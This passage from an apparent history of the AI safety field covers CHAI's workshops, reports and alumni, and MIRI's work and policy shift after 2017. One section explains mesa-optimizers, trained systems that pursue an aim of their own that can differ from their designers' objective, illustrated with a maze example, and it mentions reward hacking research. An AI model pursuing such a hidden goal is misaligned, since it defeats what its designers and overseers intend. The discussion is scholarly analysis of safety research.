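Center members Hadfield-Menell and Dragan also helped run a workshop on aligned AI at the 2017 NIPS conference, and their colleague Critch taught a Berkeley graduate course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in 2018. CHAI's *News* describes a weekend workshop that August for research interns from CHAI and MIRI, so the two groups were still training newcomers together. Gleave's organization later started its own series of alignment workshops.

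CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) mentions about 250 invitations, compared with 85 participants in 2019. Not everyone invited attends, so this isn't quite a threefold increase in attendance. Because the workshop is by invitation, its size better reflects the size of the center's network than opinion in the field.

The center's own reports feature its alumni prominently. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) devotes about three pages to their work and has separate sections on student training and on the center's effects on AI research. Russell and his staff wrote the report, which also describes their plans, so they had reason to present alumni success as the center's success. They had no comparison group of similar students who went elsewhere.

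In his *Progress Report* (2023), Russell wrote that the center aimed to "reorient the general thrust" of AI research toward provably beneficial systems, a much higher standard than placing graduates in good jobs. The alumni are in strong positions to attempt this. However, Dragan and Shah went to a company that trains the large models whose basic design Russell considers unsafe. They may make those models safer, but that would not replace the design.

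*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 620 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025. CHAI trained only a small fraction of them. The seniority of its alumni probably gives them more influence than their number suggests, but also makes them easy to notice. A fair test of CHAI's influence would follow everyone who passed through the center, including those who left the field.

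### MIRI after 2017

MIRI had no such route into universities, and from 2018 it kept most of its new results private. Juric and colleagues mentioned this policy when discussing gaps in their data, and suggested that their low counts for interruptibility and reward hacking might partly reflect research organizations' decisions not to publish. It is unclear how much the policy hid, because MIRI announced in December 2020 that the main research directions it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed.

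One idea from MIRI's circle did spread. In 2019, Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the problem at MIRI, and four co-authors published a paper on "mesa-optimizers." A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that pursues an aim of its own, which may differ from the objective its designers used in training. If engineers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training is green, the program may learn to seek green things. It would score perfectly in training, but in a maze with a red exit and a green chair, it would go to the chair.

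This problem remains even if the designers' objective is exactly right, so it usefully complemented Russell's account. Juric and colleagues called the idea important for long-term research but said its relevance to current practice was "yet to be demonstrated." Researchers now commonly distinguish outer alignment, choosing the right objective, from inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue it. Roytburg and Miller include both in their sketch of the field. MIRI therefore influenced academic research after 2017 even though it published little.

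MIRI's leaders were losing hope in technical work. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably not solve the problem in time, and in March 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its agent-foundations group, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists at ten full-time researchers, closed that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that argued for an international ban on building superhuman AI.

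Academics still remember MIRI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took some of the safety papers for their 2026 map from a list of 35 laboratories and individual researchers that includes both MIRI and CHAI. They needed the list because no peer-reviewed conference dealt only with AI safety, so a group's inclusion reflects its existing reputation and is not a finding of the study. By then MIRI had largely returned to public outreach, which in 2014 it had planned to leave to Russell and others.
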